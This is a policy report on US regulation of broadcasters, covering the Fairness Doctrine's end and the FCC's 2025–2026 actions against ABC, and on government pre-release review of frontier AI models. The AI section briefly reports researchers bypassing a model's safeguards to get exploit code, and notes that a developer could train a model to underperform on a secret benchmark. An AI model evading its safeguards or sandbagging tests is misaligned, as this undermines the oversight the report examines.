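### The last rules, 2000 and 2011

The personal attack and political editorial rules of 1967, which came from the Fairness Doctrine, remained in force after it ended. In June 1998 the commissioners deadlocked over repealing them. In the *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998), the two commissioners protested that the rules had lost their legal basis more than a decade earlier.

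In October 2000 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to repeal the personal attack and political editorial rules. According to Magarian's *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* (2008), the FCC had never ruled on requests to reconsider the rules after it disowned the doctrine. The broadcast news directors' association, which had lost its constitutional challenge to these rules in 1969, defeated them because of the FCC's delay, again without a ruling on the First Amendment. The doctrine's text stayed in the FCC's rulebook, unenforced, until 22 August 2011. The equal-time rule and the news distortion policy remained in force.

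### What happened to radio after 1987

Repeal gave researchers the comparison that the FCC had lacked in 1985. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, used it to test whether the doctrine had discouraged speech on the air. They counted the formats that American radio stations reported to an industry yearbook each year from 1975 to 1995, including only those a station broadcast for more than 20 hours a week. They sorted these into five groups: music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religion, foreign-language and mixed.

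Information made up 4.3 per cent of AM formats in 1975, about 7 per cent in 1987 and 27.6 per cent in 1995. The study found a statistically significant break in the AM figures at repeal, and no comparable effect from the FCC's removal of other programming rules in 1981. On FM, information rose only from 4.6 to 7.4 per cent between 1975 and 1995.

The timing fits the claim that the doctrine had discouraged talk, but repeal applied equally to AM and FM, and the gap between them suggests that something else was at work. FM has better sound and had overtaken AM in listening by 1979, so AM stations needed to offer something other than music. Hazlett and Sosa accept this and argue that repeal let AM stations exploit their advantage in talk. Their account explains why AM formats changed so little between 1979 and 1987, when competition from FM was already severe.

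Other changes came at almost the same time as repeal. Satellites had made it cheap to send one programme to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh, who became the most successful conservative host, began his national show in August 1988. If other stations copied his success, the figures would show a similar break a year or so after repeal. The personal attack rules also stayed in force throughout the boom, so either stations no longer feared them or reply duties were less of an obstacle to talk radio than broadcasters had claimed. One-sided radio had also flourished under the doctrine in the early 1960s, when Carl McIntire was at his peak.

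The study is good evidence that stations broadcast more news and talk after 1987, and fair evidence that repeal was one of the reasons. But it counts formats, so it cannot show whether listeners heard a wider range of opinions. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court had considered the quality of coverage as well as its volume, and a defender could fairly say that the doctrine was meant to prevent hours of talk from one side.

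### Supporters and opponents in both parties

The doctrine's repeal in 1987 drew an unusual mix of opponents. Hazlett and Sosa report protests from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP, Mobil Oil and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan. Three years earlier, Mobil and the ACLU had filed briefs on opposite sides of *League of Women Voters*. These opponents of repeal probably all wanted to be heard on stations they did not own.

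The doctrine's opponents were just as politically mixed. Reagan and Bork were conservatives, but the liberal Justice William Douglas had written in 1973 that the doctrine had "no place in our First Amendment regime", and Judge Bazelon, another liberal, had turned against it over the WXUR case. Geller, who offered the compromise, had served in the Carter administration and had come to prefer competition to rules on broadcasters' behaviour.

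Opinion later divided more by party. Several Democratic senators, including Dick Durbin and John Kerry, called for the doctrine's return between 2007 and 2009, when conservatives dominated talk radio. President Obama opposed bringing it back, while the Republican senator Trent Lott complained that "talk radio is running America". Magarian, who favours some regulation of this kind, thought self-interest on both sides had crowded out the serious arguments.

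### How much each cause explains

The growth in outlets made repeal easier to defend but does not explain its timing. The number of stations had been growing for decades, and Bazelon had already cited it as an argument against the doctrine in 1972. The FCC reviewed the doctrine in 1974 and kept it. In 1987 Congress had access to the FCC's new figures and still voted to make the doctrine permanent.

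Evidence that the Fairness Doctrine chilled speech was probably the least important reason it ended. Broadcasters had made the same complaints since the 1950s, and Friendly had published the story of the Democrats' campaign in 1975, but the FCC of 1985 was newly inclined to believe them. The evidence mattered mainly in court, where it helped the commissioners show that they had not acted arbitrarily.

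Changes in case law mattered more. Magarian sees the contrast between *Red Lion* and the 1974 newspaper case, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, as a sign that the Supreme Court had turned against such rules. But two D.C. Circuit rulings had more direct effects. The FCC held much the same opinion of the doctrine in 1985 as in 1987, yet in 1985 it kept enforcing it. In between, the court ruled that Congress did not require the doctrine and that the FCC must answer Meredith's objection.

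Deregulatory politics best explains why the FCC wanted the doctrine gone. The movement began before Reagan took office. In the last weeks of Carter's presidency, the FCC dropped guidelines that AM stations give 8 per cent of their time, and FM stations 6 per cent, to programmes other than entertainment, and it stopped limiting radio advertising to 18 minutes an hour. Reagan's appointees extended this reasoning to the Fairness Doctrine, and in 1987 he vetoed a bill that would have made the doctrine a federal statute. Had he signed it, the same stations would have been on the air, making the same complaints, but only a court could have struck the doctrine down. The justices would then have been much more likely to decide whether *Red Lion* was still right.

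## The FCC and ABC's licences, 2025–2026

Since the Fairness Doctrine ended, television stations have still had to renew their licences, ordinarily every eight years, and the FCC has kept several other powers over them. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner whom President Trump made chairman on 20 January 2025, has used most of these powers in disputes with the networks. In August 2026 ABC, which the Walt Disney Company owns, sued over the most serious dispute. The two sides set out the law and the events in ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) and the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They disagree about Carr's motives but agree on most of the dates.

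| Power | What the FCC can do with it | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest standard | Refuse to renew a licence, after a hearing | Since 1996 the FCC must renew if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse |
| News distortion policy | Act against a station that falsifies news | Needs evidence from outside the broadcast that the station meant to mislead |
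| Equal-time rule | Require airtime for a candidate's rivals | Exempts genuine news programmes, including news interviews |
| Merger approval | Block a deal that transfers licences, or accept promises in return for approval | The deal must serve the public interest |
| Timing of renewals | Demand a renewal application years early | The FCC must regard the application as "essential" to a hearing or investigation |

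The 1927 ban on censorship is also still in force, and in 2002 the D.C. Circuit held that the public interest standard does not by itself let the FCC regulate programme content. But a company waiting for the FCC to approve a licence renewal or a merger still has reason to care what the chairman thinks of its programmes.

### Three revived complaints and a merger

In January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, the FCC's outgoing leadership dismissed four politically charged cases listed by the free-speech group FIRE. Three were complaints about ABC's fact-checking of Trump in a presidential debate, CBS's editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, and NBC's decision to put Harris on *Saturday Night Live* shortly before the election. The fourth was an attempt to block the renewal of a Philadelphia Fox station's licence because of its reporting on the 2020 election.

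Within days Carr's FCC revived the cases against ABC, CBS and NBC but not the one against Fox. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the FCC said only that the dismissals had been premature and the record insufficient. The cases are not exactly equivalent, because the Fox challenger wanted the station to lose its licence, a much bigger demand than a reprimand. Still, the difference in treatment matched the president's own complaints about the networks.

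The FCC had the most leverage in the CBS case, because CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the commission's permission to merge with Skydance Media. Free Press, an advocacy group opposed to Carr, reports in *How FCC Chairman Carr Has Fueled Trump's Authoritarian Takeover* that he promised to consider the *60 Minutes* complaint in the merger review. Trump was also suing CBS over the interview. In June The Nation (2025) reported that approval was moving slowly, that Paramount had reportedly begun to influence the programme's coverage and that two senior executives had resigned.

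Paramount settled Trump's suit for $16 million in early July. On 24 July the FCC approved the merger 2–1, after Skydance promised that the new company's news and entertainment would reflect viewpoints from across the political spectrum. It also promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS for at least two years.

The promise resembles the duty to air opposing views that the FCC had called unconstitutional in 1987. To restore that duty by rule, the FCC would have had to explain its change of mind and defend the rule in court. A promise attached to a merger avoided both steps, since Skydance was unlikely to sue over a condition it had offered to close the deal. Skydance may have wanted a different kind of news at CBS anyway, but Carr did not treat the change as a private business matter. In March 2026 he said that Trump "took on the fake news media" and was winning,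 and he listed CBS's new ownership among the results.

### Jimmy Kimmel, September 2025

Unlike merger review, which ends in a written decision, Carr's first clash with Jimmy Kimmel, ABC's late-night host, involved no decision. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Kimmel made remarks on air that Carr found offensive. On 17 September Carr told a podcast host, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He added that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead".

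The same day, Nexstar, which owns many stations that carry ABC's programmes, said it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it. Kimmel returned six days later. Nexstar was then seeking FCC approval to buy a rival, Tegna, so it had an obvious reason to please Carr. It may also have found the remarks offensive, or worried about viewers who did, and the public record does not show which of these motives it acted on.

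Carr had issued no order, so ABC had nothing to appeal. Some conservatives were alarmed too. Senator Ted Cruz called the attempt at censorship "dangerous as hell", and in June 2026 Justice Gorsuch cited the episode in a U.S. Supreme Court opinion as an example of what can happen to a business that the White House dislikes. Carr himself had denied in 2019 that the FCC had a "roving mandate to police speech" in the name of the public interest, according to Pressing Issues' *Another Carr Wreck*.

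### Equal time and *The View*

In January 2026 the FCC issued a notice about the equal-time rule. Carr said that talk radio was not a target. He said of television, "If you're fake news, you're not going to qualify" for the news exemption.

On 11 February the FCC wrote to KTRK, ABC's station in Houston, about an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, on the daytime talk show *The View*. The FCC had ruled in 2002 that the programme was exempt from the equal-time rule as a news interview. In March it ordered ABC to petition for a new ruling, and gave the network less than 24 hours to confirm that it would. ABC says that the FCC had never before made a station seek such a ruling, and that earlier FCC statements allowed stations to rely on the exemption without asking first.

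The FCC has a reasonable argument on the substance. The hosts of *The View* are openly political, and if every talk show with a guest counted as news, a network could give one party's candidates hours of friendly airtime and owe their rivals nothing. The FCC argued that the equal-time law encouraged more speech, according to 560 The Answer's *ABC stations call FCC's early call for license renewal 'unconstitutional'*. The rule also does not require officials to judge anyone's opinions, because they need only count the candidates for an office.

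That neutrality depends on how officials apply the exemption. The rule applies equally to radio hosts who interview candidates, yet Carr told them they had little to worry about. His remark about "fake news" also made the exemption depend on whether the FCC trusted a programme, which is a judgement of its content. Reviewing the exemption for every talk show on radio and television would have raised the same legal question without that problem.

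### The early renewal order of April 2026

Kimmel offended the president again on 23 April 2026, with a joke about Trump and his wife. On 27 April Trump called on ABC to fire him immediately. The next day the FCC's Media Bureau, one of its staff offices, ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within 30 days. Going by the expiry dates in ABC's complaint (ABC, 2026), the licence of WTVD in Durham, North Carolina, had two and a half years left, and that of WPVI in Philadelphia had more than five.

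The FCC had made only one other such demand in more than fifty years, to a company called Bridge News the day before. The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom organisation, pointed out in comments to the FCC that the agency had never made one of a network's stations as a group. The bureau gave no reason for refusing ABC's request for 60 more days. Carr told the *Financial Times* in May, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should."

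The FCC's explanation concerns Disney's employment practices, not Kimmel. In March 2025 Carr told Disney that the FCC would investigate reports that the company took race and sex into account in hiring, promotion and pay. The FCC sent its first list of questions that June and a second in February 2026. Disney answered the second list on 21 April. The FCC says that the answer was deficient and left out documents from parts of Disney beyond the stations, and that the bureau therefore used the early renewal rule a week later to move the investigation along.

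Employment discrimination is a proper subject for a licence review. The D.C. Circuit held in 1988 that renewing a licence does not serve the public interest if the holder has intentionally discriminated in employment. Such a rule is neutral between opinions, and an official can apply it without watching any programmes. If the FCC had evidence that Disney had discriminated in this way, the company's news coverage would be no defence.

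ABC disputes the link between the employment investigation and the early renewal order. By August it had answered more than 600 requests and produced about 13,000 pages. The renewal application is a standard form, which ABC says would tell the FCC nothing useful about hiring. When a company answers questions badly, the FCC usually issues a notice proposing a fine. The FCC kept sending questions after the order, so it evidently did not need the applications to continue its inquiry. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, likewise told the FCC that early renewal was not essential to the investigation.

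The timing fits both accounts, since the order came a week after Disney's answers and a day after Trump's post. But the FCC did not send Disney its detailed, eleven-page explanation of what was wrong with the answers until 15 May, more than two weeks after the order. The bureau also went beyond employment in the order, saying that early renewal would let the FCC check whether ABC was meeting its public interest obligations "more broadly". The rule does little to prevent this broader use, because it applies whenever "the FCC regards" an application as essential.

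### The speech that ABC did not air

On 16 July Trump gave a 24-minute evening address on election security, which ABC and NBC decided not to broadcast live. During the speech he accused both networks of fraud and said they should lose their licences. On 22 July Carr said broadcasters should carry such an address, and that the FCC would consider ABC's decision in its review of the eight stations.

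This is the strongest evidence against the FCC's account. No rule requires a station to carry a presidential speech, and the decision had no bearing on whether Disney discriminated against employees. *Reason* contrasted Carr with Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman in Trump's first term. When Trump called for challenges to network licences in 2017, Pai replied that he believed in the First Amendment. Nixon made his licence threats against the *Washington Post* in private, but Trump made his on live television, and Carr, the official in charge of the licences, publicly took them up.

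Carr defended the FCC's actions against ABC by arguing that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people" (WGAU, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, 2026). He said they received free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and in return had to operate in the public interest, which ruled out news distortion, hoaxes and discriminatory diversity programmes. The FCC made the same argument in court.

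Broadcasters did accept a duty to serve the public interest in return for their licences. ABC's New York station went on the air in 1948, half a century before the FCC began to auction most new commercial licences. That bargain is a good reason for duties that the FCC writes down in advance and applies to every station, such as equal time for candidates. But it does not settle whether the public interest includes carrying a particular speech by the president. If the chairman decides that after the broadcast, the station is held to terms it could not have known.

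### ABC's lawsuit and the ruling of 25 November

ABC, Disney and the eight stations sued on 18 August 2026. To prove retaliation, they had to show that the First Amendment protected their speech, that the FCC's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. An official can still win by showing that he would have done the same thing even without the speech. The FCC argued that it would have ordered the early review anyway, because Disney's lack of cooperation had made it necessary.

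The FCC's other main argument was that ABC had sued in the wrong court. Congress sends challenges to FCC orders to the courts of appeals, and only once an order is final. ABC replied that this route would be useless because an appeals court could not undo years of improper proceedings, and the FCC could prevent an appeal altogether by never reaching a final decision. The timing of renewals strengthens this objection. The law bars the FCC from granting a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires, so it could not have approved WPVI's application until July 2031. Until then it could only refuse the application, try to revoke the licence or leave the matter open.

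At the hearing on 6 October, ABC's lawyer compared the review to a looming execution by guillotine and said it was already affecting editorial decisions weeks before the midterm elections, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026).

Judge Loren AliKhan ruled for ABC on 25 November, rejecting the FCC's motion to dismiss the case and granting a preliminary injunction that stops the review while the case continues. She wrote that this was "not a close case" (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). She found that ABC's speech had probably caused the FCC's early renewal order. She described a "call-and-response" between Trump and Carr, thought it "no coincidence" that the order had followed Trump's post by a day, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric as "his marching orders" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks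 FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

ABC had also asked the judge to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to coerce its editorial choices. She refused because ABC had not specified what threats it feared beyond the renewal proceedings (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The refusal is understandable, since courts prefer to forbid definite acts. But it left Carr free to make another remark like the one about Kimmel, and ABC would have to go back to court if he did.

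The ruling is preliminary, and AliKhan, a Biden nominee, decided only that ABC would probably win. The FCC called the decision wrong on the facts and the law and said it expected to prevail. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among its three commissioners, welcomed the ruling and called the FCC a "paper tiger". That is easier to say when the company involved is as large as Disney. Even with Disney's lawyers and a judge who saw little doubt about the outcome, ABC spent almost seven months under the order.

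### How a review can change programmes without revoking a licence

The FCC told the court that the review did not harm ABC, because the stations could keep broadcasting during a hearing and any appeals, even if the FCC refused to renew their licences. This is legally correct, but it leaves out the effect on the people who choose the programmes. While a review is open, anything a station airs may become part of the case against it, as ABC's decision about the July speech did. Editors do not know which choice will matter, and a wrong guess could put the station out of business, so they will hesitate to book a guest who adds a little to one day's programme.

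In a sworn declaration for ABC, Eric Lieberman said that before the FCC's inquiry, *The View* chose political guests for their news value, their appeal to the audience and the schedule. Now ABC also considers whether the FCC might cite a guest as a reason not to renew a licence. As of August, no candidate had appeared on the programme since the inquiry began in February. ABC had passed over several candidates and left out video clips it would otherwise have shown. Partly because it feared reprisals, it also streamed Trump's July address online, which it would not ordinarily have done.

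Lieberman was a witness for a company trying to win a lawsuit, but his evidence is still better than most of what the FCC relied on in 1985 when it found that the Fairness Doctrine discouraged speech. He described changes to a named programme and gave the date they began. Separating the causes is harder, because ABC attributed the changes at *The View* to the equal-time inquiry and the licence review together. The inquiry started more than two months before the review, and a station that might owe airtime to every rival candidate has a reason to avoid candidates even if its licence is safe.

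The FCC called the effects on ABC's speech minimal and "self-inflicted". All self-censorship is self-inflicted in one sense, so the law asks how a reasonable speaker would respond. Judge Loren AliKhan found the review enough to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness because the possible penalty was "existential" (quoted in Inquisitr, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026). That finding did not require her to measure how much ABC's speech had changed.

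ABC also resisted, which is evidence against any claim that the review had silenced it. It kept Kimmel, declined to put the July speech on its main network, and ran commercials asking viewers to write to the FCC, which received more than 150,000 brief comments, most of them in favour of renewal. This was a change from shortly before Trump returned to office, when the network paid $15 million to settle his defamation suit.

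Smaller broadcasters are less able to resist FCC pressure. The FCC investigated KCBS, an AM radio station in California, over its reporting on immigration agents. The Associated Press later found that the station had demoted a popular anchor and cut back its political programming, even though the FCC had not revoked its licence.

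## US government review of frontier AI models before release, 2026

Congress gave the FCC its power over ABC's licences, but it has not required developers to get a licence for an AI model. Even so, in June 2026 two leading American companies kept new models from the public because officials wanted them to. The Commerce Department sent an export-control order to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the White House asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to limit a release.

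The Trump administration came to office opposed to regulating AI developers. It began to change course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software first, and the White House opposed a plan to add another 70. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Officials then argued for weeks about how strict a wider testing programme should be and whether to make it compulsory.

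### Executive Order 14409

President Trump chose a voluntary programme, at least on paper. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers. The third section covers frontier models and gives officials 60 days to set up two things.

Officials had to set up a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems. They also had to choose the score or other threshold that would make a model a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a given model has crossed that threshold.

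The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get a covered model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to give the model to those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that, though press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before release.

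The same section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

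The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out to clients that the order sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer. It added that a developer would have little chance of challenging a decision that its model was covered, because the record would be classified and there is no defined standard.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it turned both models off for everyone.

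According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

The government did not publish the letter or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may help to develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but had never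 used one against all foreigners.

For 18 days, the US government required a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the requirement on 30 June, writing that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The rule formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers, so in practice the rule removed a product from the market.

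The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. The company tested whether eight other models could produce the same exploit, including one from OpenAI's previous generation and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight did. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so other researchers could check it. The government published no evidence of its own.

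On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick's terms required Anthropic to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic said it had also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and had offered staff and computing power for joint research.

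Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The change concerned computer security, and Anthropic announced it, but officials had still got a developer to alter what its chatbot would answer without issuing a rule about answers. The FCC obtained Skydance's promises about CBS in much the same way in 2025.

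### Why officials were afraid

The government had good reason to worry about these models. The House Republican Policy Committee wrote in a summary of the executive order that advanced models can find previously unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with very little human input. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

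Since Fable 5 was the same model, only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Anthropic had conceded that no developer could make such safeguards perfect and that someone would probably find a way to bypass them entirely. An official who learned of one successful bypass three days after the release could not easily know whether a worse one would follow. The Next Web, citing anonymous sources, also mentions a concern that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos through the exploit.

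Giving the government and selected companies a head start may also be justified even if the safeguards hold, because hospitals, banks and water companies need time to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers have the same tools. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, used this argument to defend the order's provisions for supplying advanced models to public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations called the order a good start but wanted more robust policy.

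These arguments support early testing and staged release better than they support the June directive. A ban on all foreign users also took Fable 5 away from the people who were using it to fix software. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing unit, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department stopped a release whose protections its own experts rated highly.

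### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Lutnick discussed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that it would treat other models of that calibre the same way.

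OpenAI's own tests partly supported this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, did about as well as Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while writing only a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete attack unaided.

The preview began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies were taking part and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's announcement was vaguer, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman's memo to staff was the most explicit of the three, saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to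 slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth", and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made many changes during them.

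### The framework nobody outside can read

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents. Officials went through it with industry on 4 August, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also attended. The White House has no plans to publish the framework, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), so only the companies taking part can see it. Outsiders do not know whether foreign governments count as trusted partners.

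The order requires the benchmark to be secret, but not the framework. Hiding the benchmark makes sense because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government might learn which abilities worry the United States. An enemy would seem to gain much less from knowing how long a review takes, who chooses the partners or how a company can object.

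In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Anyone can copy these models once they are published, so their developers cannot start with 20 approved customers and widen access later. A rule written around staged release could therefore shut them out, whatever its purpose.

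Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published the framework. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

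The secrecy makes later releases hard to interpret. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in phases from 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It may have done so at the government's request, under the framework, or because it thought a phased release was safer.

### No known demand about political content

There is no public evidence that officials used any of these reviews to ask for a change in what a model says about politics. The executive order covers models based only on their cyber ability, and the changes Anthropic described concern hacking.

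The government has not published the June letter, however, and the public does not know what OpenAI changed. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding control of content as a condition of release, but he does not report a case. He bases this fear on the administration's treatment of its critics and on its separate order against "woke AI" in government purchasing. These are reasons to seek the documents, but not evidence of what they contain.

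Some people suspected that the June directive had a different motive, because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security reported the speculation and said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later counts against this theory, since OpenAI had no such dispute and also had to wait. But OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order after its release and lost a product that customers were already using.

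### The likeness to a broadcast licence

| | Broadcast licence | Review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | Probably export law for Anthropic, and only a request for OpenAI |
| Test | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity", with decades of published rulings | A classified benchmark, and whatever officials ask for in meetings |
| What officials can choose | Who gets a frequency, which mergers go ahead, when a renewal starts | Who gets a model early and, in practice, when everyone else does |
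| Record | Published orders, and a hearing before a refusal | A letter, talks and a framework, all unpublished |
| When the company must return | Every eight years | With each sufficiently capable new model |

A secret benchmark could be quite precise. A fixed score for hacking ability would leave an official much less room for bias than the phrase "public interest" does, and it might well meet the U.S. Supreme Court's call, in the Lakewood case about newspaper boxes, for neutral criteria that limit the official. But with a secret benchmark, a developer who suspected that a rival had an easier test could not find out. A licensor can also apply a precise test to one company and not to another, and only a public record would reveal this.

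In June and July the government had no finished benchmark. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A radio station in 1927 could at least measure its wavelength and transmitting power. Anthropic has started drafting a common scale for bypass methods with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its criteria include how much new ability an attacker gains and how easily others could find the technique. The scale could supply the missing standard, although the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

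Timing gives officials more power over AI companies than it gave the FCC over broadcasters. When the FCC reviewed ABC's licences, it could tell the court that the stations were still on the air. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, and OpenAI's ordinary customers could not use GPT-5.6 until the talks ended. A new model is also its maker's best product for only a short time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6, so a 30-day delay would have used up about half of that period. An official can cost a company a great deal of money just by delaying a release, and the company will return with another model before the year ends.

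### The argument over "de facto licensing"

Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he argues that together the steps let the administration set the standards, choose the early users and decide when the public gets a model, as a licensor would. He thinks the export order threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only. In one of his hypothetical examples, a president gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The secrecy would make such a choice hard to discover.

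Writers elsewhere on the political spectrum reached similar conclusions. In a post published the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation, which had defended early access for the government, called the programme a de facto regime of involuntary licensing. The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, was more cautious, saying the "chaotic" ban on foreign users might show how the order would work.

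The administration's main defence is the text of the order, which bars nothing, requires nothing and disclaims any licence. The White House also describes all testing and meetings as voluntary. Conner calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the disclaimer, but this overstates the legal point because the directive most likely rested on a separate statute. Defenders can also cite a source who told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation for its cooperation. OpenAI said the limited preview was the best route to a wide release.

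The critics still have the stronger argument about GPT-5.6. Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers one by one, OpenAI said it disliked the process, and the wide release came only after officials had finished testing. Courts that look for coercion ask whether the official has power over the listener. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman on 24 June, headed the department that had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market 12 days earlier, and that action could put pressure on Altman even if Lutnick did not mention it. The question is more open for models released since August, because a company might now decline a review without suffering harm, but no developer is publicly known to have tried.

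## Conditions on AI bought by the US government, 2025–2026

The US government can also influence AI models as a customer. Federal agencies use chatbots to draft documents, write code and analyse intelligence, and they may reject a product for reasons that would be unlawful grounds for refusing a licence. The Trump administration set two conditions on these purchases, one on what a model says about subjects such as race and sex, and the other on what the military may do with it. The military condition led to two conflicting court rulings on when a buyer's decision becomes a punishment for speech.

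### The order against "woke AI"

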